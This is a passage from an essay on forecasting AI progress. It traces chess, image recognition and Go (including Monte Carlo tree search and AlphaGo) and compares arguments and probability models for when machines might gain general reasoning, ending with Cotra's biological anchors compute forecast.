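*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. One weakness was poor robustness, meaning that a network could go wrong when an image changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers had already found that altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a network misname an object. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) reviewed earlier comparisons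 and described work in which people still did better than networks on artificially modified images.

The contest did not test scene understanding. If a photograph showed a man running after a hat in the wind, a network could earn full credit by answering "cowboy hat", without recognizing that the man was chasing the hat or why. Interpretation in Shapiro's broad sense would include recognizing both.

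The ImageNet results refute only part of the belief that vision is AI-complete. A machine can name objects in ordinary photographs about as well as a trained person without being able to do much else. In 2015 it was still an open question whether a machine could understand everything in a scene without general intelligence.

### Why the chess method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue won at chess, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* explained why the same approach would not work for Go.

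A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, and a Go player about 200. Looking ahead fourteen moves in Go produces a tree with 200^14 endpoints. Even if pruning works perfectly and halves the exponent, about 10^16 remain. At Deep Blue's speed of about 200 million positions a second, a computer would need a year and a half to choose one move. The same calculation for chess gives about five minutes.

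Faster computers alone would not have solved the problem, because nobody knew how to score the positions at the ends of the branches. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones all have the same value, and a single move can doom a large group that looked safe. Strong players judge these situations by recognising patterns that they find hard to describe.

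Programmers tried to put this knowledge in by hand. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of its time, recognised about 1,100 patterns and used some 200 strategic ideas such as "attack a weak group". Even so, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, told the newspaper that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. He thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best humans. The article added that such a victory would be a sign of AI becoming as good as real intelligence.

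David Levy, a chess master, had a better record as a forecaster. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years, and he won the bet. He later correctly predicted 1997 as the year a program would first defeat a reigning world champion in a match. For Go he predicted about 2035. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he explained that if experts could not say why one position was better than another, programmers could not get that knowledge into a program.

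### Random games and the forecasts of 2014

Around 2006, programmers found a way to do without the missing knowledge. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, describe the method, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the branches of its tree to a position it wants to investigate.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
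3. It records the win or loss for every position along the branch it followed.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program spends more time on moves that are doing well, but it also returns to moves it has tried less, in case their early results were bad luck. At the end it usually plays the move with the most wins, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 games is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10.

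This worked surprisingly well. In 2009 Fuego, a program that Schaeffer and his co-authors helped develop, beat a world-class professional on a small 9 × 9 board. By 2014, a program called Crazy Stone could beat professionals on the full board when given four extra stones, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a program would win without extra stones in "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar figure that year by extending the recent rate of improvement. The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita came closer in 2011, when he extrapolated the trend at that time and expected programs to overtake the best humans in about four years.

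### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The predicted decade turned out to be less than two years. In January 2016, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced a Go program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. The program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil the previous October.

AlphaGo kept the tree search but guided it with convolutional networks similar to those that label photographs. These networks treated the board as a 19 × 19 image.

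AlphaGo's first neural network, the policy network, estimated how promising each possible move was. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, using the move the player chose as the correct label. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more likely and those from its losses less likely. The second network, the value network, gave AlphaGo the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write by hand. It estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and it learned from millions of positions in these self-played games, with the eventual result as the label.

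During a game, the search chose which move to investigate next by calculating a score for each one. In slightly simplified form, the score was:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total number of simulations from this position, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores.

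For example, let c be 1 and N be 100. Suppose move A has had 60 simulations, with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.4. Its score is 0.55 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.62. Move B has had only 9, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.3, so its score is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.80. The program simulates B next, although A has done better so far, because B has had far fewer simulations. Each further simulation of B shrinks its bonus.

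When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and updated Q for the moves that led there. When its time ran out, it played the move it had explored most often.

After AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui, Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee Sedol, one of the greatest living players, might still win. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in March 2016. According to *Computer Go*, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, more than thirty years after programs had reached the level of a human beginner.

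Part of the surprise came from an increase in the people and computing power devoted to Go. Coulom and most of his rivals worked alone or in very small teams, while DeepMind had some fifteen to twenty people on AlphaGo and tested versions on as many as 280 graphics processors. A forecaster who extended the trend from the small teams implicitly assumed that nobody would make such a large effort. An assumption about how many years a problem will take can therefore be wrong even if it correctly estimates the work required.

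Later in 2017, DeepMind trained a new version without human games. It learned only by playing against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same learning method for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and was given only the rules of each game. It beat the leading program in each. At chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for its opponent, Stockfish, because its network was much better at picking out the moves worth examining.

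AlphaZero's method was more general than Deep Blue's. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues had written that no machine-learning approach had truly succeeded at playing arbitrary games from their rules alone. But DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. Chess, shogi and Go also all have exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result.

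### Priors that were wrong in both directions

Papert's team expected vision to be much easier than it was. After researchers had failed for decades, the Jargon File placed vision as far away as human-level intelligence, which was too pessimistic, at least for recognising objects. In most of the failed attempts, people had specified what the program should look for. Their failure was good evidence that this approach would not work, but much weaker evidence about how hard vision would be for a program that learned from examples.

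Levy made a similar mistake about Go. He was right that experts could not explain their judgement, but he assumed that a program could acquire it only through an explanation. AlphaGo's networks learned from experts' moves and the results of games. Levy's excellent record of forecasting computer chess did not help him, because chess programs had improved for decades by a method he understood, and he had not allowed for the method that proved decisive in Go.

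These cases give some support to the ordinary-difficulty view. People thought that image recognition and Go required something close to human intelligence, but machines learned to do both without it. Anyone who now argues that general reasoning must come last because it requires real understanding should explain why the same argument failed for Go.

The successes in image recognition and Go may not be good precedents for general reasoning, because both depended on an enormous amount of practice at the task itself. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. AlphaGo trained on 30 million positions from human games, and could generate as many more as it needed because the rules always determine who has won. General reasoning, by definition, can't depend on practice at each new problem. The two successes are good precedents only if practice on some problems can teach a machine to solve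 very different ones, which neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo had to do.

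## 2018 to 2021: the argument for expecting general reasoning to be no harder than vision or chess

Chess, image recognition and Go are useful precedents for general reasoning only if general reasoning is the same sort of problem. Between 2018 and 2021, several writers on the future of AI argued over whether it is, mostly in blog posts and comments. They largely agreed about what machines could do, but disagreed about what this implied for the abilities machines still lacked.

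### The argument in four premises

Between 2018 and 2021, nobody seems to have published the whole argument for expecting general reasoning to be no harder for machines than vision or chess. The following version is a reconstruction from points made by different people, none of whom endorsed all of it.

1. We have little direct evidence about how hard general reasoning is for machines.
2. When we lack direct evidence about an ability, we should base its difficulty prior on similar abilities that machines have already acquired.
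3. Chess, image recognition and Go are similar to general reasoning. Machines lacked each of them for decades, and many people thought that each required general intelligence.
4. Nothing else we know in advance marks general reasoning out as harder. Our intuitive sense of its difficulty doesn't, because the same sense misled people about chess and vision.

It follows that general reasoning should get about the same difficulty prior as chess, image recognition and Go.

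Tobias Baumann, who wrote *Thoughts on short timelines* in late 2018, would reject the claim that we know so little. He thought forecasters could consider the rate of progress in AI, how other technologies had developed, and whether general intelligence is one thing or many. If AGI were ten years away, he would have expected ground-breaking results all the time, and he had seen nothing comparable since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. He said he would be impressed by, for example, a program that could play many board or video games well after training on only one. He put the probability of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%.

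His example was well chosen because each AlphaZero network had learned only one game. A program that could apply its skill to new games would have been the missing step between Go and general reasoning.

### One method for several abilities

The best support for treating these abilities as similar came from Alex Zhu's 2020 essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* The neocortex is the part of the brain responsible for perception, language and abstract thought. Zhu asked whether it contains many specialised mechanisms or one general learning procedure that different regions apply to different information.

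Before he knew about deep learning, Zhu thought intuitive pattern recognition was the hardest and most mysterious part of intelligence. He thought recognising a face, saying a sentence and judging a Go position might each depend on a different, very complicated mechanism. He was surprised that one method, training a neural network on a huge amount of data, matched or beat people at classifying images, producing speech and playing Go. Most of the tools were decades old and had lacked only data and computing power.

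Success at Go surprised him most, because he hadn't expected a method that worked for sight and sound to judge Go boards well. A good judgement of a board sums up a lot of strategic reasoning, and moving one stone can reverse it.

Zhu also described evidence from biology. When researchers fed visual signals into the part of a young ferret's brain that normally handles sound, it developed into a working visual system. Blind people who learn to read Braille or find their way by echoes use their visual cortex to do it. He allowed that each region might instead carry several built-in programs and switch on whichever one suits the signals it receives.

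This is good evidence that vision, speech and Go are more alike than they look. It is weaker evidence that general reasoning is like them, because Zhu was writing about intuition, and reasoning also involves working through consequences. A comment on *How uniform is the neocortex?* objected that AlphaGo and AlphaZero use more than deep learning. Zhu's own figures for AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, show how much lookahead adds. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui. With lookahead it reached 5,185, a gain of over 2,000 points on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. DeepMind could program the lookahead easily only because Go has exact rules, whereas someone facing an unfamiliar problem usually has to work out the rules first.

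Zhu suspected that much of the disagreement about AI timelines comes from differing views on how closely a neural network's "intuition" resembles ours. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had predicted since 2009 that human-level AGI would arrive in the 2020s. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, denied that deep learning was capable of real perception and thought AGI was more than a century away.

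### Soares and Carlsmith

The most detailed argument of the period is in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Carlsmith had concluded that there was at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070. Soares thought this was much too low, partly because he gave AGI a probability above 80% within about fifty years. (Rob Bensinger summarised Soares's later replies, so their wording is not Soares's own.)

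Soares pointed out that fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because AI couldn't recognise ordinary images, play Go or the strategy game StarCraft, write simple programs, or solve Winograd schemas. These schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a reader needs common sense to know what "it" is. By 2021 machines could do nearly all of these things. He thought the remaining gap to AGI was "made mostly of intangibles". He placed good programming and theorem proving right next to AGI, so he didn't count them as exceptions.

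He also drew on the history of invention, which he thought showed that experts can point to specific technical obstacles when a technology is very far away. In his view, AI had left that stage a few years earlier, but he admitted that the world might look much the same whether a technology was close or only fairly close. He said that if someone built AGI in two years, or ten, he would have no right to complain that some other achievement should have come first, though he wasn't claiming that anyone was about to build it.

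Finally, Soares had tried to adjust his expectations until AI progress was faster than he predicted about as often as it was slower. He ended up expecting a lot of progress.

Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument but much less certain. He thought some task could still turn out to be very hard despite impressive progress elsewhere. He compared this to emulating a human brain on a computer. Neuroscientists had made exciting discoveries for over fifty years, yet he thought it quite plausible that they had done less than half of the work.

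Carlsmith also suggested that the shortage of concrete hurdles might result from how people make tests. Researchers have more reason to build a precise test of an ability once machines are close to having it. Before that, the ability may be hard to describe except vaguely. Outside of tests, people spend their days doing an enormous number of things that AI couldn't do in 2021. To dismiss all of those as intangibles, Soares would have to assume that machines will take over most human work at about the same time, and Carlsmith asked why Soares believed that.

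Carlsmith also doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to recognise a hurdle. Engineers can say what fuel and materials a very fast interstellar spacecraft would need, because they understand the physics. AI researchers were searching without that kind of understanding, so their failure to name an obstacle was only weak evidence that none existed.

He asked whether Soares would have said, before machines could recognise images or play Go, that these things had to happen first. If not, it was unclear what made them different from the many tasks machines still couldn't do. People might have made Soares's argument for decades, each time pointing to whatever task machines had most recently mastered.

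Soares replied that he did have such hurdles in mind, especially things the human brain does easily in half a second. He said there was a reasonably solid argument that AGI was not close when AI could only search a game tree and couldn't find the shapes and edges in a picture. He didn't think any of the remaining hurdles made as convincing an argument. He had also noticed that before 2014 it was fashionable at conferences to declare AGI far off because of some specific failure, but that afterwards people became nervous about saying what AI would not do within a few years.

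The answer works better for vision than for Go. People who called vision AI-complete did name it in advance, though they expected it to arrive together with general intelligence, not as an early step towards it. If vision was a necessary step, one fewer remains. General intelligence doesn't seem to require Go, which most people can't play, so the success at Go is only an example of how long a difficult ability took.

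Soares's position shares something with both sides of the dispute over difficulty. He used the hurdles AI had already cleared to argue for a shorter timeline, as someone who holds the ordinary-difficulty view might. But he also expected the best programming and theorem proving to arrive at the end, which is close to the order the hardest-last view predicts. Unlike most people who hold that view, he thought the end could be near. Carlsmith said he wouldn't be all that shocked by five years, though two was pushing it.

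### The chance that general reasoning comes last

On the ordinary-difficulty view, general reasoning is no more likely than any other ability to be the last that machines acquire. Suppose we list ten abilities that machines lack, including general reasoning, and have no reason to expect any one of them to be harder than another. Every order in which machines could acquire the ten is then equally likely, so the chance that general reasoning comes last is 10%. With n abilities, it is 1/n.

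Now suppose that seven of the others have fallen and general reasoning has not. It had a 3/10 chance of being among the final three, and a 1/10 chance of being last. The chance that it is last, given that it has survived this long, is therefore:

(1/10) ÷ (3/10) = 1/3

In general, once machines have mastered k of the other abilities, the chance that general reasoning will be the last of the n abilities to be mastered is 1/(n − k). With ten abilities, the chance rises from 10% at the start to 33% after seven others have been mastered, 50% after eight and 100% after nine. It rises because fewer abilities are left that could take longer, although we have learned nothing specific about general reasoning.

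The same record is also evidence for the hardest-last view, which predicts that machines will succeed at the other abilities first. If general reasoning was bound to come last, it had a 100% chance of remaining unsolved after the first seven successes, compared with 30% if the difficulties were interchangeable. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should now put about 77% on the hardest-last view, because 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3) is 0.77. Someone who began at 10% should move to about 27%. The view would be refuted if general reasoning arrived before some of the other abilities.

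These figures depend heavily on how we list the abilities. If we count chess, shogi and Go as one ability, or split image recognition into plants, animals and furniture, n and k both change. *The AI Progress Paradox* compares a run of successes by language models to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but doesn't lead us to expect the player to win the Tour de France next. If the seven successes are really the same success repeated, they are much weaker evidence than seven separate successes would be.

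General reasoning may also need to be split. If it consists of three separate skills, a list of ten becomes a list of twelve. Before machines have mastered any of the twelve, the chance that one of those three comes last is 3/12, or 25%.

### Durations from chess, vision and Go

We can estimate dates from the time that earlier abilities took, though not from the order of events. Chess took 47 years, from Shannon's paper in 1950 to Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Image recognition took 49 years, from the Summer Vision Project in 1966 to the ImageNet results of 2015. Go took 48 years, from the first Go program in 1968 to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016. The mean is 48 years.

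Work on general reasoning has gone on for longer. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* describes AGI as one of the central aims of AI research since the field began in 1956. Whether machines still lack general reasoning in 2026 depends on the definition, but if they do, researchers have been trying for 70 years. How much this should lower our expectations depends on what we assume about the distribution of times needed to solve such problems.

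An exponential distribution assumes that success is equally likely every year until it happens. With a mean of 48 years, the chance of success within the next t years is:

1 − e^(−t/48)

The chance of success within ten years is about 19%. The 70 years of failure don't affect this figure, because we assumed that the yearly chance is known and constant.

A heavy-tailed distribution allows for some abilities that take a very long time. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the chance that an ability takes longer than T years is proportional to 1/T. An ability that has already taken 70 years will take more than 80 with probability 70/80, or 87.5%, so the chance of achieving it in the next ten years is 12.5%. The long wait lowers this chance because it suggests that the problem is one of the hard ones. The calculation does not use the 48-year average.

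| Chance of success within | Exponential, mean 48 years | Pareto, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19% | 12.5% |
| 30 years | 46% | 30% |
| 50 years | 65% | 42% |

The chance of success reaches one half after about 33 more years in the exponential model and after 70 more in the Pareto model. Davidson began his forecasting model with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the yearly chance as unknown and lowers the estimate after each failure. After 70 failures, the basic rule gives a 12.3% chance (1 − 71/81) of success in the next ten years, almost the same as the Pareto figure.

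Even the lower of these figures is far above Baumann's 1–2%. If the yearly chance were constant, a 1–2% chance per decade would mean an average wait of about 500 to 1,000 years. Baumann didn't quite believe this, since he was writing about AGI and not reasoning alone, and he could have expected faster progress after the first decade. But the calculation gives an idea of how much harder than chess a task has to look to justify such a low figure.

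The 48-year mean deserves little weight because the three durations are suspiciously similar. If they came from an exponential distribution with that mean, the chance of all three falling within two years of each other would be only about 1 in 600. Part of the agreement must come from luck or from the choice of dates. For example, the period for vision could start at an earlier experiment, or end later because networks still make errors in interpreting scenes.

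A more serious problem is that all three cases are successes. The sample leaves out the abilities that machines still lack, so the average is too low.

For an exponential distribution, the usual way to account for unsolved abilities is to add up all the years of trying, including the years spent on those abilities, and divide by the number of successes. Chess, vision and Go contribute 144 years. Adding the 70 years for general reasoning makes 214, and dividing by three successes gives a mean of about 71 years. The chance of solving general reasoning in the next decade then falls from 19% to 13%. If the sample also included two other abilities that had gone unsolved for 70 years each, the mean would be 118 years and the chance about 8%. Including a few failures therefore changes the estimate at least as much as the choice between the two distributions.

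### General reasoning may contain the other abilities

One objection to treating the difficulties as interchangeable is that general reasoning may be built from abilities such as vision and language, and so can't arrive before them.

In a comment on *Thoughts on short timelines*, a reader named Matthew argued that a generally intelligent system is one that is good at many kinds of task and can coordinate them efficiently. He saw no need for a special insight, because natural selection must have built intelligence in small steps. He expected machines to match people at one precisely defined task after another, and he gave AGI by 2030 a probability of at least 20%. Another reader, Brian, mostly agreed but said coordinating the skills was plausibly the hardest part of AGI. Software can already do many of the tasks in a company executive's job, but he thought doing the whole job as well as a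 person would require AGI. Matthew accepted that this weakened his case.

If, as the objection says, general reasoning has m of the other abilities as parts, we have to discard every order in which it comes before any of them. Among the remaining orders, it comes last with probability (m + 1)/n. With ten abilities, of which four are parts, the chance is 50% instead of 10%. If all nine others are parts, it is 100%.

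But this matters only while machines lack some of the parts. Suppose machines have acquired seven of the abilities, including all four parts. General reasoning is then as likely to come last as either of the other two remaining abilities, so its chance of coming last is 1/3, the same as before. Anyone who uses this objection therefore needs to name a part that machines still lack, as Brian did with coordination. Vision is a weaker candidate because machines have largely acquired it.

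We should also be careful about inferring the parts of general reasoning from how people think. *General intelligence* points out that human programmers have to reuse brain regions that evolved for seeing and hearing, and gives this as one reason we are bad at programming. An AI might use specialised mechanisms instead. Blind people reason well, so even human reasoning doesn't depend on sight, although it may use some of the same brain tissue.

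### Whatever is left gets the name

Another objection is that people may apply the term "general reasoning" to whatever machines can't yet do. If they do, the chance that "general reasoning" remains unsolved after seven successes is 100% on either view, so the calculation above can't favour one over the other. The 70 years of failure aren't evidence for either view, because people would have stopped applying the term to any task that machines mastered.

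People do change what they count, and they often have good reasons. *The AI Progress Paradox* attributes this to the way some problems become apparent only gradually. For example, a self-driving car has to keep to its lane before anyone can find out how it copes with rubbish blowing across the road, and it has to cope with rubbish before it drives far enough to meet many fire engines. Apparently nobody foresaw that people would put traffic cones on driverless cars to confuse them, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Similarly, almost anyone would once have said that passing a school biology exam at the highest level took substantial reasoning, but GPT-4 showed that vast knowledge and fairly shallow reasoning were enough.

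In a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked whether critics who kept finding new blunders in new language models were moving the goalposts. He thought the answer depended on what the critics were asking, which might be whether people think the way these models do, or whether enlarging the models is the best way to build better AI. A new blunder may be good evidence about how a model works without being a reason to think it will remain incapable for long.

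The fair solution is to specify the ability in advance, as Baumann's test of learning many games from one does. Brian suggested a program that could learn Atari video games in about as many attempts as a person needs. More recently, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) based its sceptical case on sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, and on the ability to assess the quality of one's own thoughts. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* also names specific hurdles, and argues that in many jobs a system that is right 90% of the time has little value if people are right 99.999% of the time. Sceptics like these state their criteria in advance rather than relabelling abilities afterwards, so machines could prove them wrong.

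Soares was right, though, that good tests were becoming harder to find. Around the time of GPT-3, *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* noted that the field was running out of prominent challenges like Go and StarCraft. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025) made a similar point about tasks that can be scored objectively. By 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* was discussing what might replace the traditional test format, though it added that one person could still make an interesting visual test in a week for fun. Carlsmith's reply still applies. Tasks that are easy to score are a selected set, and machines could learn to do all of them while much human work remains beyond their abilities.

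Optimists can relabel too, by choosing a definition that machines are about to meet. Matthew had defined AGI by performance on precisely specified tasks. Seven months later he said that systems might pass such tests and still be unable to automate much work, which would make the milestone unimportant. He now thought AI was probably at least 30 years away.

### One mechanism or many heuristics

In the argument so far, general reasoning is one item on a list. It may be a single mechanism, which a machine either has or lacks, or a large collection of rules of thumb. Baumann thought forecasters should estimate, among other things, which of these is true. He argued that if intelligence is a collection of skills, AGI requires progress on many fronts, just as improving the overall quality of cars does, so sudden jumps are unlikely.

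According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "intelligence" in three senses in his 2014 book: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. Skill at prediction and planning could be one mechanism, while the ability to do most human tasks sounds much more like a collection.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) argues that general intelligence comes from a single mechanism. Its main analogy is with Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any possible computation given enough time and memory. A machine either has this property or doesn't, and a simple machine can have it. The essay holds that general intelligence is similar, and describes it as the ability to form a new concept and immediately use it to plan, without first learning by trial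 and error.

Suppose you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, read the rules, and had an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. You could see from the rules that the centre square is valuable, without playing thousands of imaginary games. According to the essay, a language model can't do this. It can work out 3 + vulpnftj when told that vulpnftj is −1, but only by putting the new name into a general procedure for variables that it learned in training. The essay acknowledges that reasoning from the rules and applying a learned procedure are hard to tell apart from outside, because a model with enough procedures could handle nearly any problem a tester thought of.

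A commenter on the essay used the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that Turing-completeness is a very low threshold, which computers crossed decades ago, and that the hard part has been finding good programs to run on them. The commenter suggested that animals and existing AI systems may already have whatever general mechanism there is, and that humans pulled ahead because language and culture let them accumulate better ideas. The commenter added that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all required some core of general intelligence, but each turned out to be possible without it. The essay's author answered that culture would be useless to an animal that had no mechanism for planning with new concepts.

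Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute avoided the choice by equating general intelligence with the general development of new capabilities. A research organisation made up of people and specialised programs could have general intelligence in this sense without any one program being a general reasoner.

If general reasoning is a single mechanism, treating it as one item beside chess and vision is reasonable, and the 19% for the next decade is at least the right sort of calculation. If it is a collection, it is complete only when the slowest part is. Suppose it has five parts, each independent of the others, with an average duration of 48 years. The average time to complete all five is:

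48 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 110 years

If the collection is still incomplete after 70 years, and we don't know which parts are finished, the chance of completing it in the next ten years is about 12%. With ten parts, the chance is about 6%. So a forecaster can believe that every component of reasoning is exactly as hard as chess and still expect general reasoning to take much longer.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and Zhu's evidence counts against it. The same method solved image recognition, speech and Go within a few years, even though they had looked like separate problems. If one method also works for most of the components of reasoning, machines will tend to master them at about the same time, and the number of components will matter much less.

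## 2020 to 2021: how an assumption about difficulty becomes a forecast date

A forecast based on a list of abilities depends on how the forecaster draws up the list. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told Filan in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that people drew opposite conclusions from the same achievements. Some thought machines had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so success was a thousand years away. Others thought researchers had already solved vision, hearing, movement and language and only had to combine them. Cotra wanted to forecast something easier to measure, so she asked how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when a developer could afford it.

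Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) introduced a model usually called "biological anchors" because its estimates start from the human brain and its evolution. She used it to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her rough standard was AI that makes the economy double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Such a system might not count as AGI, because it could lack some abilities as long as it automated a wide range of work.

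### From the brain to a training run

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. For a neural network roughly the size of a human brain, Cotra's estimate is the product of three numbers:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOP the network performs in a subjective second, which is the time the network takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, a subjective second covers about three or four words. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the network needs to get one unit of feedback. N is the total number of samples, or units of feedback, in training.

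To estimate F, Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly one operation per second for each connection between neurons. She guessed that a transformative system could work with a tenth of that power. But human designs are usually worse than evolved ones (a camera is bulkier than an eye and records less detail), and she thought this would raise the requirement about a hundredfold. The two adjustments give an F of 10^16.

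For N, she extrapolated from existing neural networks. A network that performs more FLOP per subjective second usually has more adjustable weights, and more weights require more samples to set.

Suppose H is 30,000 subjective seconds, a little over eight hours, and N is 10^14, a round number chosen for illustration. The training run then needs 10^16 × 30,000 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 300 billion times as much as GPT-3's training used.

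Cotra did not know which horizon length was right, so she spread her probability over three ranges. She also considered other ways of estimating the requirement. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. Thirty years at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to about 10^24, which she raised considerably because machines learn less efficiently than people. The evolution anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons, on the assumption that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a system with as many weights as the human genome has bytes. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the typical requirement under each hypothesis and the probability Cotra assigned to it:

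| Hypothesis | Typical requirement (FLOP, with 2020 methods) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

She called these probabilities the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machine-learning systems had always needed more experience than people to learn the same task. She also reasoned that if a transformative system cost only a million dollars to train, somebody would already have trained one.

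### What horizon length measures

Cotra defines horizon length as how much data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance (quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon*). A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, so its horizon is less than a second. If a program's only feedback is whether it won or lost a ten-minute game of StarCraft, the horizon is ten minutes. For a student who spends an hour on a maths problem and then looks up the answer, it is an hour. Natural selection is the extreme case, because an animal may live for years before it does or doesn't reproduce.

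A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If designers told an image classifier whether its answer was right for only one image in ten, it would need about ten times as many images, but it could process them all at once. Making coffee involves walking to the kitchen, filling the pot, waiting for it to boil and pouring. If the only feedback is whether there is coffee in the cup, the system must finish the whole sequence before it gets any feedback. Its designers can shorten the horizon by rewarding each correct step, but only if they know which steps are correct.

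Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would be about as long, because horizons were already getting longer. The Atari game-playing programs of 2015 took account of rewards only about seven seconds ahead, compared with five to ten minutes for the StarCraft and Dota programs of 2020.

Assumptions about a task's difficulty enter the model through the horizon length, H. The brain's computing power is the same whether a person is summarising an article or running a company, and N depends mainly on the size of the network. A forecaster who thinks machines will learn to summarise years before they can run companies can therefore represent this only by giving the two tasks different values of H.

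Horizon length is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it captures how slowly feedback arrives, not how much thought a task takes. Proving a hard theorem in an afternoon has a shorter horizon than running a bakery for a year. The formula has no natural place for the view that general reasoning is hard because it requires a special insight rather than a lot of slow practice. Someone who holds that view could move probability to the last row of the table, but that would express only a belief that the requirement is enormous.

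Horizon length is also easy to confuse with time horizon, a later measure from the research organisation METR. Time horizon is the length of task a finished model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Horizon length is the time between units of feedback in training, so a model that learned only by predicting words would have a very short horizon length, even if it could complete tasks that take a person a whole day.

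### From computation to a date

Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could afford each year and how quickly the requirement would fall. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to grow rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required computation.

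Because these trends are exponential, an enormous difference in difficulty becomes a modest difference in dates. If a task needs k times as much computation, and the computation available for training grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is:

delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

A horizon 1,000 times longer needs 1,000 times the computation. If g is 5, the delay is 6.91 ÷ 1.61, or about 4.3 years. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply slower growth of about 2.5 times a year, even including better algorithms, so the delay is nearly eight years. Lengthening the horizon from one second to thirty years, a factor of about a billion, adds 13 years at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

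Combining the full range of requirements with these trends gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave her 2020 estimates as a roughly 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

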